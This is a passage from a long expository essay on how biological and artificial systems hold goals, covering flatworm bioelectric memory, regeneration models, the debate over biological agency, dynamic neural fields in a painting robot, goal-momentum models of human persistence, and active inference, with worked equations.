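Blocking gap junctions does not always cause a permanent change. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes briefly treating another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, with octanol after decapitation. Some worms grew heads shaped like those of three other species. Their brains and the distribution of their stem cells changed to match, but their genomes did not change. Over the following weeks, the intact worms remodelled these heads into the usual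 shape for their species. The worms therefore passed slowly through the other species' head shapes in morphospace, whereas the number of heads in the other experiment persisted through every later cut.

### How voltage could hold a pattern

Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane. Pumps and channels move charged atoms, called ions, in and out of the cell, and the balance between these flows sets the voltage. Some channels open or close depending on the voltage, so the voltage also affects the flows that produce it. This feedback can give a cell two stable voltages. The two-attractor equation, dx/dt = x − x³, is a crude model of such a cell, with x = +1 standing for one stable voltage and x = −1 for the other.

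Gap junctions pull the voltages of neighbouring cells together. For two cells with voltages x and y,

dx/dt = x − x³ + g(y − x)

dy/dt = y − y³ + g(x − y)

where g measures how easily current flows between them. With g = 0.2, one cell can remain at about 0.77 and the other at about −0.77. If g is above one third, this difference is unstable, and after any small disturbance both cells end up at the same voltage. The pair can therefore store a boundary between a high region and a low one only while the connection is weak enough.

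A connected neighbour also helps keep a cell from switching states. A cell on its own at +1 switches if a push takes it below 0. With g = 0.2 and a neighbour that stays at +1, the push has to take it below about −0.28. Blocking the gap junctions removes this protection, so a disturbance can switch one cell without switching the other. The new difference remains when the drug washes out and g returns to 0.2, but it would disappear at g = 0.5.

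Larger groups of cells can hold many patterns. If the connections between cells are weak enough, each cell can be high or low regardless of its neighbours, so 20 cells have 2²⁰, or about a million, stable patterns.

A voltage pattern can determine body shape only if it affects growth. Changes in voltage can move signalling molecules such as serotonin and alter the activity of genes. In flatworms, the protein β-catenin is involved in one of the chemical signals that separate head from tail. Suppressing it produces extra heads, and increasing it produces a second tail. After a cut, the voltages in the remaining piece could help determine where the head signals appear. The new tissue would have to recreate the voltage pattern as it grew for the pattern to guide regrowth after the next cut.

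*Bioelectric gene and reaction networks* (2017) describes a more realistic model, in which voltage and chemical signals regulate each other. Some of these networks have hysteresis, meaning that their state depends on past as well as present conditions. They can also spontaneously form stable spots and stripes of voltage. This shows that a voltage memory is possible in principle. The flatworm experiments support the idea that voltage affects regrowth, but nobody has traced every step from a stored pattern to a finished head.

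### Cells that remember a signal

A voltage pattern could hold information about shape, but growth must also stop at the right point. Bessonov, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory*, offer a computer model of how this might work. Each cell on a square grid sends out a signal that weakens with distance and receives signals from all the others. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between cells i and j, the total signal that cell i receives is

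uᵢ = Σ 1/dᵢⱼ²

where the sum runs over every other cell. A cell in the middle of the body receives more than one at the edge, so the signals carry information about the body's shape.

After an amputation, each surviving cell retains its old signal, uᵢ*, and compares it with the new one. Growth then follows these rules:

1. A new cell must touch a cell at the wound or another new cell.
2. It must not raise any surviving cell's signal above the remembered value.
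3. Each surviving cell sends out a growth signal in proportion to its shortfall, uᵢ* − uᵢ. Of the places that the other rules allow, the new cell appears where the combined growth signal is strongest.

For example, three cells, A, B and C, sit in a row, one unit apart. A receives 1 from B and 0.25 from C, for a total of 1.25, and B receives 1 from each side, for a total of 2. Removing C leaves A and B with 1 each, so A is short by 0.25 and B by 1. A new cell directly above B would add 0.5 to A's signal, which is too much, so rule 2 excludes it. The rules allow C's old place and the squares just above and below it. The growth signal is about 1.06 in C's old place and 0.55 in each of the other two, so the new cell appears where C was. Both shortfalls then fall to zero, and growth stops.

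The model correctly restored parts of rectangles, ellipses and letters of the alphabet. It also regrew either a one-headed or a two-headed body from the same trunk, depending on the signals its cells had retained. Without rule 2, the new growth spread outside the original outline.

The method is fragile, however. Removing one more row of cells could make the new growth go wrong, because distant cells receive too little signal to detect an error. The simulations also stop if a signal exceeds its remembered value by a tiny amount, usually between one part in ten million and one part in a quadrillion. Real chemical signals are far noisier. Even a signal carried by a billion molecules would vary by chance by about one part in 30,000. Bessonov and colleagues present the model as a proof of principle and say that nobody yet knows whether cell memory operates in regeneration.

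They also cite an experiment that they think supports memory. If a seven-day-old tadpole loses its tail and has seven days to regrow it, the new tail is the right size for a fourteen-day-old tadpole. But a cell that remembered only its signal from day seven would stop growth when the tail reached its day-seven size. So if tadpoles store a target, it has to change as they grow.

Shreesha and Levin studied what happens when a misplaced cell has to pass through cells that are already in the right places and do not move. They modelled an embryo as a grid of black and white cells that had to rearrange themselves into a smiling face. A cell was "stressed" if its colour was wrong for its position, and it could move by swapping places with other stressed cells. In one version, cells in the right places blocked stressed cells. In another, a stressed cell passed its stress on to these neighbours, which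 then opened a path. Embryos whose cells shared stress reached the target faster.

The researchers supplied the smiling face, and the program used it to decide which cells were stressed. The model therefore shows how cells might coordinate repairs once they have a target, but not where a real embryo could store one. Shreesha and Levin also report that an observer could not infer the target from the pattern of stress alone. An observer who also saw the colours could infer it easily, because changing the colour of every stressed cell would reveal the face.

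### A stored target or several stable states?

These results can support two interpretations. In the first, tissue stores a target shape, compares its current shape with that target and corrects the difference. In the second, tissue has several stable states and moves into one of them after a disturbance, without comparing anything. The literature often mixes the two. For example, Durant and colleagues call the voltage pattern a "bistable pattern memory switch", and *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, a Tufts University thesis, uses the phrase "multistable anatomical targets".

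Levin prefers the stored-target reading partly because of what it would let engineers do. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) contrasts stored targets with systems where a complex pattern emerges from simple local rules. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, such rules produce small shapes that glide across a grid, but it is very hard to work out how to change the rules to make a shape glide at a different angle. With a stored target, an engineer could change the target and let the cells build the new shape. This is a good reason to look for a stored target, but it isn't evidence that evolution produced one.

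Most of the repairs fit either reading. The regrowing limb and the tadpole's face both converge on a normal shape from different starts, as any system does within a basin of attraction. But the cryptic worms look the same as untreated worms and regrow differently, so a worm's visible shape cannot by itself determine what grows back. Something else must last from one cut to the next, which could be a stored target or simply the tissue's current state.

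The range of possible outcomes is more informative, because a stored target, like a thermostat's dial, should allow more of them than a few attractors do. So far, octanol has produced only a few outcomes in *Dugesia japonica*, the species with the lasting second head, as expected if the worm has only a few stable states. Bessonov and colleagues reply that a second head can be grown anywhere on a flatworm's body and regrows in the same place after amputation. They argue that a standard model of chemical patterns would need an implausible number of stable states to allow for every position.

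*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) cites older observations that after a deer's antler is injured, the antler that replaces it the following year can grow an extra branch at the same spot. The deer has shed the injured antler by then, so the record of the injury must be somewhere else in its body. The injury also makes the new antler depart from the normal shape. If the observations are right, a deer can store the location of an injury, which evolution did not specify in advance.

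Even so, a large number of possible positions does not rule out the second reading. Twenty weakly connected cells, each with two stable voltages, have about a million stable patterns between them, enough to record many positions, much as computer memory does with bits. Such a pattern could serve as a stored target if the rest of the tissue used it to guide repair. The two readings therefore differ more in whether the tissue compares its shape with the stored information than in how that information lasts.

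The cryptic worms are hard to explain under the first reading. If a normal-looking worm stored a two-headed target and kept comparing itself with it, it should grow a second head without being cut. Durant and colleagues' worms kept one head until someone amputated it, and even then only about a quarter grew two. The comparison may start only after an injury, or the worm may store an unstable balance between two outcomes, which a cut resolves one way or the other. The second explanation doesn't require a target. Continuing comparison more easily explains the *Girardia* heads and the transplanted tails, which changed shape after the original wound had healed, although a slow approach to an attractor would look the same.

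Two experiments could separate the readings more clearly. In the first, researchers would try to write a voltage pattern for a head in a new position, wait for the drug to wash out, and check whether the head grows there after several cuts. In the second, they would look for the error signal that the first reading requires. The signal should shrink as the missing part grows back, and keeping it high should make growth continue past the normal stopping point. A system with several stable states needs no such separate signal. Shreesha and Levin say the molecules involved in sensing stress are still largely unknown, so the second experiment may have to wait.

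### Is it useful to say that tissues have goals?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, object to describing such results in terms of agency. They mainly dispute the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that this capacity cannot be tested, because an experimenter can remove a protein from a wound and see whether the wound still heals, but cannot remove its "agency" and leave everything else in place. A goal of healing also does not predict when a wound will fail to heal or turn into a tumour.

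They also share Barandiaran and Rama's worry that any end state, even a cell's death, could count as a goal, and they ask for something detectable other than the outcome. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that what looks like a goal in a simple organism is an adaptation that natural selection produced and that works through feedback mechanisms. They describe what others call a cell's "choice" as a system with several attractors moving to one of them.

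The flatworm experiments partly meet the demand for something detectable. Before cutting the worms, Durant and colleagues could measure a difference in voltage between untreated worms and cryptic ones, the only ones that could grow two heads. The evidence for the altered state therefore did not depend entirely on how the worms regrew. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that the voltage then explains the result, and that calling it a goal adds nothing.

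They also object to Levin's view that cognition comes in degrees and extends down to cells. They point out that birds evolved gradually from wingless ancestors, but that it would not help to say those ancestors could fly a little. In Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026), DiFrisco similarly calls agency a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too sweeping. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he says they "tilted at a broad target", though he agrees that anyone who claims mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency needs strong evidence. Levin does not fit that description neatly, since he studies ion channels and gap junctions and wants researchers to understand the mechanisms at every level. But he also wants to use goals and cognitive terms in cell biology, so the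 criticism of psychological language still applies to him.

Levin had already set out his defence in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024), before their paper appeared. He says that a framework should be judged by whether it leads to new experiments and discoveries, and that explaining results afterwards is not enough. He treats scientific concepts, even familiar ones such as "pathways", as metaphors that can be more or less useful. Describing a tissue as having a set point, for instance, suggests looking for the set point and trying to rewrite it.

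The recutting of the cryptic worms is a good example for Levin, because many researchers would have assumed the drug had not worked on these animals and discarded them. Researchers looking for a hidden memory had a reason to cut them again. But the idea of a bistable switch, which does not involve agency, would have given them the same reason. A metaphor can also lead to useful experiments without being true.

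Levin would say that a two-headed worm has a new target, which its cells rebuild as reliably as they once built the old one. DiFrisco and Gawne define a goal as an outcome that selection favoured in the past, so unless selection favoured two heads, they would say the worm is repeating the result of an evolved mechanism that has gone wrong. Both sides would expect it to grow two heads again after the next cut.

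A better test would be one whose result nobody knows in advance, such as the experiment Durant, Lobo and colleagues proposed in their 2016 review. Some flatworm species have rounded heads and others have pointed ones. Researchers would kill half the stem cells in a round-headed worm, replace them with stem cells from a pointed-headed species, wait for the two kinds to mix, and cut off the head. No model at the time predicted what shape would grow back, or whether growth would stop.

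## How does a brain hold a goal and let it go?

A two-headed flatworm keeps regrowing two heads until someone treats it again. A goal that persistent would get in the way of a person making tea. She has to hold on to her goal while the phone rings and the kettle boils, then drop it once the tea is made or she finds that the tin is empty. But the more firmly her brain protects the goal from interruptions, the harder it should be to drop.

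Dynamic field theory describes mathematically how neural activity could hold a goal and then let it go. In *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, Tekülve and Schöner (2024) use it to control a simulated robot that paints blocks.

### Activity that keeps itself going

A dynamic neural field describes a population of neurons that respond to some quantity, such as colour. Each position x in the field stands for one value, so activity at one position means blue and activity at another means yellow. The activation u at each position follows the equation

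τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + h + s(x) + ∫ ω(x − x′) σ(u(x′)) dx′

Here τ sets the speed of change, h is a negative resting level, and s is the input from the senses or from other fields. The integral adds up the influence of every position x′. The function σ is close to 0 when activation is well below zero and close to 1 when it is well above, so only active positions affect the others. The weight ω is positive for positions close together and negative for those further apart.

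Active neighbours therefore excite one another and inhibit everything else. A strong enough input at one position produces a peak of activity there, which sustains itself and keeps rival peaks from forming. In the theory, an intention is a stable peak of this kind.

A single position that excites itself with strength c shows how a peak can outlast its input:

τ du/dt = −u + h + s + cσ(u)

Suppose h is −5 and c is 8, and let σ switch from 0 to 1 when u rises above zero. Without input, u can rest at −5 with the switch off or at 3 with the switch on. A brief input of 6 turns the switch on, and it stays on after the input ends. A disturbance that lowers u from 3 to 1 has no lasting effect. But if another part of the network inhibits the position by 4, the upper state would be at −1, where the switch is off, so that state no longer exists and u falls. When the inhibition ends, u settles at −5.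 The inhibition is a bias that removes the attractor, as in the two-attractor equation.

If c is only 4, the position can't stay on by itself. It needs an input of more than 5 to switch on and more than 1 to remain on. Dynamic field theory uses both peaks that need continuing input and peaks that don't.

An intention that supports itself needs something to end it. In Tekülve and Schöner's model, this is the condition of satisfaction, a part of the network named after the philosopher John Searle's term for the state of affairs that would fulfil an intention. The intention sends a prediction of its end state to a matching field, which also receives input from the senses. Suppose each input has a strength of 3 and the field rests at −5. Either input alone raises activation only to −2. If both arrive at the same position, activation reaches 1 and a peak forms. This peak activates a node that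 inhibits the intention. Once the intention is off, its prediction disappears and the node switches off too.

This serves as the test in the carpenter's test-operate-test-exit loop, without a program that runs through the steps. Tekülve and Schöner add a condition of dissatisfaction, which ends a failed intention. It becomes active if the intention doesn't succeed within a certain time, or if the network detects a mismatch between the predicted and actual results.

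### A robot paints a block

The robot is a vehicle with an arm and a camera. Its simulated world contains small cubes, which serve as canvases, and taller blocks, which serve as paint buckets. By trying combinations, the robot has learned what colour each paint gives on each canvas. Its "desire" is a fixed colour that it should produce.

In one run, the desire activates a learned rule that requires yellow paint, so the robot first has to find a yellow bucket. Its memory of that part of the scene contains a purple bucket, a purple canvas, a yellow canvas and a yellow bucket. The intention to recall supplies two cues, "yellow" and "tall". "Yellow" raises activation at the places of both yellow objects, and "tall" raises it at the places of both buckets. Only the yellow bucket's place receives both inputs, and a peak forms there.

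Until this point, another node has kept the intention to drive switched off, so that the robot doesn't set out without a destination. Successful recall inhibits that node and releases the intention to drive. A peak forms at the target position and the robot moves toward it. The network blocks the position signal during the movement and lets it through again when the robot stops. The new position matches the target, so the condition of satisfaction for driving becomes active and switches the intention off.

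The robot then reaches for the bucket and picks up paint. This completes the collecting stage and releases the next one, applying the paint. The robot has no canvas of the required colour in its memory, so recall fails about 22 seconds into the run, and a condition of dissatisfaction ends the attempt. The robot explores and finds an object of the right colour, but the object is a bucket. A second condition of dissatisfaction becomes active, and exploration resumes. Eventually the robot finds a suitable canvas and sprays it. The overall intention to paint stays active throughout and ends only when its own condition of satisfaction becomes active.

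So stable peaks and well-placed inhibition are enough for a robot to complete a long task despite two setbacks. But Tekülve and Schöner designed the connections that put the steps in order, and they call this part of the model "somewhat rudimentary". They also say that the desire has only trivial dynamics. It is a fixed colour with no competitor, so the robot can abandon a failed action but never has to decide whether painting is still worthwhile.

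### Goals in the prefrontal cortex

Some neurons at the front of the brain keep representing a goal after it disappears from view. *Representational Switching by Dynamical Reorganization of Attractor Structure in a Network Model* (2011) describes recordings from a monkey that had learned to move a cursor to a goal on a screen. The goal appeared briefly, and then the monkey had to wait. One neuron fired faster when the goal was in certain positions, and it kept firing faster after the goal vanished. Around the middle of the wait, its activity began to reflect the coming action instead. The monkey had not yet moved, so reaching the goal can't have ended the neuron's goal signal. Other neurons carried the goal's position for the whole task.

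A brain might also hold a goal through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) simulates a network with such changes. It measures the ratio of the distance between the network's states for different goals to the variation in its states for the same goal. With the temporary changes, this ratio rose when the goal appeared and stayed high through the delay, but without them it fell soon after the cue ended. A high ratio means that the goal can still be identified from the network's state, but it doesn't show that the network would return to that state if disturbed.

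### People who hold on too long

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) studied how people choose between several goals that each take time. Participants played a card game in which they collected cat, hat and car tokens. Seven tokens of one kind made a suit worth ten points, and an incomplete suit was worth nothing. In each round, the player chose a kind and turned over a card that might give a token.

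Within a block of 30 rounds, one kind was easier to get than the others, for example with an 80 per cent chance against 20 per cent. The easy kind changed with every new block, and players knew when a new block began. They could switch suits at any time without losing tokens, which reduces the influence of sunk costs, the reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in. Aenugu and O'Doherty ran four versions of the game, with 44, 49, 67 and 39 people.

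Suppose a player has five cats and two hats when a new block makes cats hard to get (20 per cent) and hats easy (80 per cent). She needs two more cats, which will take 10 rounds on average, or five more hats, which will take 6.25, so she should switch to hats. If she had six cats instead, she should stay with cats, because the last one would take only 5 rounds on average.

For comparison, Aenugu and O'Doherty built a computer player that estimated the chances and favoured the suit it could finish soonest. In about 40 per cent of rounds, its choice differed from the suit with the most tokens. In those rounds, people chose the suit with the most tokens more often than the computer's choice, in every type of block. The comparison was somewhat harsh on people, because the computer player had the true chances, while they had to discover which kind was easy.

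The score is a fairer test. Even when the computer player had to learn the chances, it completed significantly more suits than people did in the first two versions. The gap was largest in blocks where one kind was much easier than the others. The gap was not significant when the chances were 60 against 40 or 55 against 45, where looking ahead helps little. A second computer player ignored the chances and always favoured the suit closest to completion. People did slightly better than this player in the first version and no better in the second.

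In the third version, Aenugu and O'Doherty told players how large the difference in chances was, but not which kind was easy. These players did better but still did much worse than the first computer player. People often left the most advanced suit, tried another, and then came back, so they were not just slow to change.

### Progress multiplied by speed

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this behaviour with an idea from physics. A heavy object moving fast is hard to stop, and they propose that a goal has something similar:

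goal momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Progress is the fraction of the suit that is complete. For the player with five cats and two hats, momentum is 5/7 × 0.2, or about 0.14, for cats and 2/7 × 0.8, or about 0.23, for hats, so momentum correctly ranks the hats higher. In Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?*, Aenugu says that momentum approximates the time needed to complete a goal well. The approximation is poor for a goal that the player has barely begun. With four cats and no hats, the cats will take 15 rounds on average and the hats 8.75, but momentum for the hats is zero.

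The full model allows a new goal to have some value by adding a separate number for each goal. If m is the fraction complete, v the learned rate of progress and b the extra number, the value of a goal is

Q = vm + b

After each round, the model compares the old value with the new one:

δ = γQ(after) − Q(before)

The rate v then changes by αδm, and b changes by αδ. Here α is the speed of learning, and γ is slightly below 1, so distant rewards count for less. If the player gets no token, δ is negative and the goal loses value.

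Q falls slowly when a player stops getting tokens. Suppose a player has five of seven tokens, with α at 0.4 and γ at 0.95. One round without a token lowers Q by about 3 per cent, and ten consecutive rounds lower it by about 26 per cent. A simple running estimate of the chance of a token, with the same α, falls by 40 per cent after a single failure. A player who relies on momentum will therefore persist for a while after a goal has become a bad choice.

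This model fitted people's choices better than the alternatives in all four versions. The alternatives included an imperfect form of the forward-looking computer player, a mixture of the two computer players, and a model in which players look for the easy kind and stick with it. Every model also included a habit term that made players more likely to choose a goal they had often chosen before, so habit alone doesn't explain the result.

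The momentum model described 72 per cent of players better than the stick-with-the-easy-kind model did in the first version, but 58 per cent in the third, where players knew the size of the difference. In that third version, the remaining players completed more suits.

The fourth version separated momentum from looking ahead by using suits of four, six or eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but the cars are 75 per cent complete and the cats only 50 per cent. When Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted the forward-looking model to people's choices, it predicted a preference for the four-token cat suit, which the players did not show. The players did tend to avoid the middle suit in some blocks, and the momentum model did not fully reproduce this.

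Momentum in this model is an estimate of value, despite its name. Nothing in the equations returns to a particular state after a disturbance, and Aenugu and O'Doherty did not compare the model with one that has attractors.

### Attractors in trained networks

In a later preprint, *Goals as dynamical attractors*, Aenugu looks for attractors in recurrent neural networks, whose activity at one step feeds into the next. She trained networks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward, and also trained networks to imitate the choices of people pursuing extended goals. She reports that attractor-like patterns can develop in the networks' internal activity and that progress toward a goal changes the properties of these patterns.

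An attractor is hard to recognise in a network with many variables and constantly changing inputs. Aenugu therefore developed numerical measures of how much a pattern of activity behaves like an attractor. She checked them on dynamical systems she had generated for the purpose, then used the measures to examine how the attractors in her networks changed with context.

Any such measure has to distinguish an attractor from activity that lasts only because an input supports it, and the two can look similar. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* compares a hand-built attractor network with a trained recurrent network on a problem with two good paths of nearly equal value. Both networks settled on the better path and held it against weak pushes. A strong push toward one location on the other path made each network represent that entire path. When the push ended, the hand-built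 network kept the new path, but the trained network went back to the old one because it had only one stable state for that problem, while the hand-built network had two.

A network could have a separate attractor for each goal and stay in whichever one it entered. It could instead have a single attractor that moves whenever the goals' estimated values change, in which case it would behave much like a system that simply chooses the goal with the highest value.

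Aenugu proposes a circuit to explain how a brain might produce several attractors. In this circuit, the neurons for each goal excite themselves and inhibit those for other goals, much as in a dynamic field. These fast interactions hold the current goal. A slow momentum signal, which builds up with progress, and a context signal strengthen or weaken this hold.

A circuit of this type can produce a switching cost, the extra time and mental effort that people need when they change tasks. For example, two positions like the earlier one could represent goals A and B. Each rests at −5 and, when active, excites itself and inhibits the other, both with a strength of 4. If neither is active, B needs an input of more than 5 to switch on. If A is active, B needs more than 9. The extra 4 comes from A's inhibition, without any separate penalty for switching. Once active, A stays on as long as its own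 input is above 1, so an input far too weak to start it can keep it going.

The preprint claims to show that switching costs come from this kind of resistance. In *Building agency*, the doctoral thesis she defended in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) calls the same idea a hypothesis. That seems the better word, because showing that a circuit can produce a switching cost isn't yet evidence that people's switching costs arise that way.

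*Goals and subgoals are dissociably represented in hierarchically organized behavior* (Aenugu, 2026) reports early results from brain scans of 29 people who played a game in which goals had subgoals. Activity related to the identity and momentum of the main goal appeared in medial frontal and parietal regions and in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward. Activity related to the momentum of subgoals appeared in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Different areas also responded to unexpected results for goals and for subgoals, and variation in the momentum signals predicted how readily people switched.

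These findings are preliminary, since they come from a poster abstract without statistics and 29 people is a small sample for explaining differences between individuals. They suggest that the brain tracks something like momentum at two levels. But activity would also rise and fall with momentum if the brain were estimating value, so the scans don't help decide whether goals are attractors.

### When stubbornness pays

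The card players lost points by persisting, but the game put persistent players at an unusual disadvantage because the chances changed abruptly every 30 rounds and switching carried no penalty. Aenugu and O'Doherty also simulated games in which the chances drifted gradually. In those games, the momentum model did almost as well as the forward-looking computer player, and it needed less calculation because it didn't have to project each goal into the future. The momentum model fell behind when the chances reversed suddenly.

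Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue more broadly that people's attachment to their goals, though it often looks irrational, may come from mechanisms that are useful overall. A stable goal saves the mental effort of comparing every possible goal. Someone who reconsidered her career each morning would have less time for her work. A stable goal also shields decisions from interference, as when the robot's intention to paint survived a failed search. Finally, it can motivate a person when no reward is in sight, such as a medical student who has years of exams ahead of her before she performs an operation.

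*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people can treat a new, abstract image as a reward if it counts toward their goal, but that they learn less well from such outcomes. The proposed explanation is that keeping a goal active uses resources that would otherwise go into learning. If so, this offsets some of the first advantage, because a person who sticks to one goal saves the effort of choosing again but still uses resources to keep it in mind.

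It is also too easy to argue that a bias is adaptive, because someone can nearly always imagine circumstances in which it would help. The simulations avoid this problem by specifying the circumstances. They support stubbornness where prospects change slowly, but they don't test its other advantages. An experiment to test those would have to penalize reconsidering or distract players often, and check whether the more persistent players earned more.

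### Goals as criteria

All these accounts treat a goal as one thing that a brain keeps or drops. Aenugu's thesis, for example, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent wishes to occupy in the future. The psychologist Bernhard Hommel rejects this view in his theory GOALIATH ("GOALs guide Intentional Actions THrough criteria", 2022).

Hommel assumes that people remember actions together with their perceptible effects. In his theory, what we call a goal is a set of criteria for selecting among these memories. The criteria come from biological drives such as thirst, from acquired needs such as the need for achievement, and from short-term aims such as following an experimenter's instructions. Each criterion activates the actions whose effects match it. The activated actions compete, and the one with the best overall match wins.

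Suppose a woman's thirst counts for 3, her hurry for 2 and her wish for company for 1. Drinking from the tap satisfies the first two and scores 5, while going to a café satisfies the first and third and scores 4, so she goes to the tap. If someone cancels her next meeting before she has had a drink, her hurry drops to 0, and the café now scores 4 and the tap 3. Only the weight of one criterion has changed, though an onlooker might say that she dropped one goal and adopted another.

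The theory can explain behaviour that looks like a compromise, and Hommel doesn't expect that behaviour to be fully coherent or rational. It easily explains why thirst stops guiding her, since thirst fades when she drinks. It has more trouble with an instruction to paint a block blue, which doesn't fade by itself once the block is blue. Something has to detect the success and remove the criterion, and that would closely resemble a condition of satisfaction. To explain the card game, the theory would also need a criterion that favours progress, and researchers would have to estimate its weight from people's choices.

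GOALIATH conflicts less about dynamics with the attractor view, because a competition that settles on one winner can be movement toward an attractor. Hommel disagrees with the idea that the brain holds a single end state and steers by it.

### Attractor or running estimate?

So far, the data from people favour a slowly updated value estimate. The momentum model has outperformed several alternatives in four samples totalling 199 people, and nobody has yet shown that an attractor model predicts the same choices better. Aenugu reports attractors in artificial networks, but a network that learns to imitate people may reproduce their choices by a different mechanism.

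A player's persistence with one suit doesn't show that self-sustaining neural activity maintains the goal, because a value estimate can produce the same persistence. Progress raises the goal's value, a higher value makes the player more likely to choose it again, and choosing it brings more progress.

The two ideas may also describe different parts of one mechanism. *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* presents a model of mice that experimenters trained by using light to trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. In the model, attractors represent the animal's goals. Learning from dopamine creates these attractors, and further dopamine widens their basins. Here value determines which attractors exist and how strong they are, and the attractors hold the goals.

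Interrupting a player without changing the value of any goal could show whether a value estimate alone controls her choices or each goal has its own attractor. Suppose she is collecting cats, and an experimenter makes her collect hats for a few rounds without giving her any tokens or new information about the chances. If a value estimate alone controls her choices, she should go back to cats no matter how strong the interruption was. If each goal has its own attractor, she should go back after a weak interruption but sometimes stay with hats after a strong one, as the hand-built planning network stayed on its new path.

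The card players' habit of returning to the most advanced suit after leaving it is closer to the first result, although they left by choice and learned something about the chances while they were away. Aenugu's circuit could also produce this return, because its momentum signal changes slowly and would outlast the switch. But then the slow signal would explain the return, and the attractor would explain only how long they stayed each time.

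## How does a system weigh futures that have not happened?

The card players may have followed a running estimate of each suit's value without imagining the rounds to come. But a person whose tea is too hot can think about how waiting, adding cold milk or taking a careful sip would turn out before she does any of them.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, contrast a person with tea, which simply cools. In a fever, sweating corrects a temperature that the body has already reached, whereas a person who takes a tablet acts on a belief about what it will do.

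A thermostat, like sweating, corrects an error that already exists. Someone who hears that a cold night is coming may turn up the heating while the room is still at its target of 20 degrees. But acting early doesn't prove that a system compares futures. A heating system with an outdoor sensor also starts early, because it follows a fixed rule that turns up the heat whenever the air outside gets colder. To choose between futures, a system has to predict the results of at least two actions, including some it will never take.

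### Avoiding surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston bases his theory of both kinds of behaviour on his free energy principle, according to which a system that persists behaves as if it were avoiding surprising observations. An observation o is surprising if the system's model of the world gives it a low probability, P(o), and its "surprisal" is −ln P(o).

The system also has beliefs about what caused the observation, and these can be wrong. Variational free energy combines the two problems:

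F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, Q(s) is the system's current belief about it, and P(s|o) is the belief the system should hold after observing o, according to its model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is the sum of Q ln(Q/P) over all possibilities, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

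Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being in the shade and 0.1 to being in the sun. The animal would feel hot nine times in ten in the sun and one time in ten in the shade, so the probability of feeling hot is 0.18, with a surprisal of 1.71. If the animal feels hot but still gives shade a probability of 0.9, its free energy, F, is 2.08. Given the heat, the model makes sun and shade equally likely, and adopting that belief lowers F to 1.71. To reduce F further, the animal has to change what it feels. If it moves and then feels cool, F can fall to 0.20.

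So perception reduces free energy by changing beliefs, and action reduces it by changing observations. Friston calls the combined process active inference.

The 0.9 is an odd expectation because it stays the same even if the animal is standing in a desert. It is a preference expressed as a prediction. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) connects such preferences to dynamics by treating preferred states as attractors that minimise variational free energy. So far, the theory is a probabilistic version of negative feedback.

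### Scoring a plan

Nobody can calculate variational free energy (F) for observations that have not been made yet, so the theory uses a different quantity, expected free energy, for planning. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that variational free energy depends on beliefs about states, while expected free energy depends on a course of action.

Let Q(o) be the outcomes that a plan predicts and C(o) the outcomes that the agent prefers, both written as probability distributions. The plan's score is

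G = KL[Q(o) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(s) H[P(o|s)]

and lower is better. The first term is the risk, or how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, which measures how uninformative the observations would be. H is entropy, the same measure of variety that Conant and Ashby used, and it is high here if one state of the world could produce many different observations.

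Take an agent that prefers food with probability 0.9 and no food with probability 0.1. It can see clearly whether there is food, so every plan has zero ambiguity. If a plan predicts food with probability p, then

risk = p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1)

The agent's goal is a distribution of outcomes to match, and a plan that matched it perfectly would leave the agent without food one time in ten. A plan with a 0.8 chance of food has a risk of about 0.04, and one with a 0.3 chance has a risk of about 1.03. A plan that makes food certain has a risk of about 0.11, so it ranks below the plan with a 0.8 chance and about level with one that has a 0.74 chance.

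A hungry animal presumably doesn't prefer a 0.8 chance of food to certain food. The formula favors the 0.8 plan because it defines risk as the average surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes. The average surprisal is 0.54 for the 0.8 plan and 0.11 for certain food, so certain food would win easily on this measure alone. But the entropy is 0.50 for the 0.8 plan and zero for certain food, so subtracting it gives the 0.8 plan a risk of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for certain food.

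*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives an equivalent formula that makes this subtraction easier to understand. It replaces risk and ambiguity with utility and information gain, and the 0.50 becomes the information the agent gains by finding out whether there is food. The agent gets credit for this information even if it never uses it.

A modeller can mostly avoid the problem by choosing a stronger preference. If the agent prefers food with probability 0.99, certain food has a risk of 0.01 and a plan with a 0.8 chance of food has a risk of 0.43. But if the preference is exactly 1, every plan that might fail has infinite risk, so the agent can't rank a good chance of food above a poor one.

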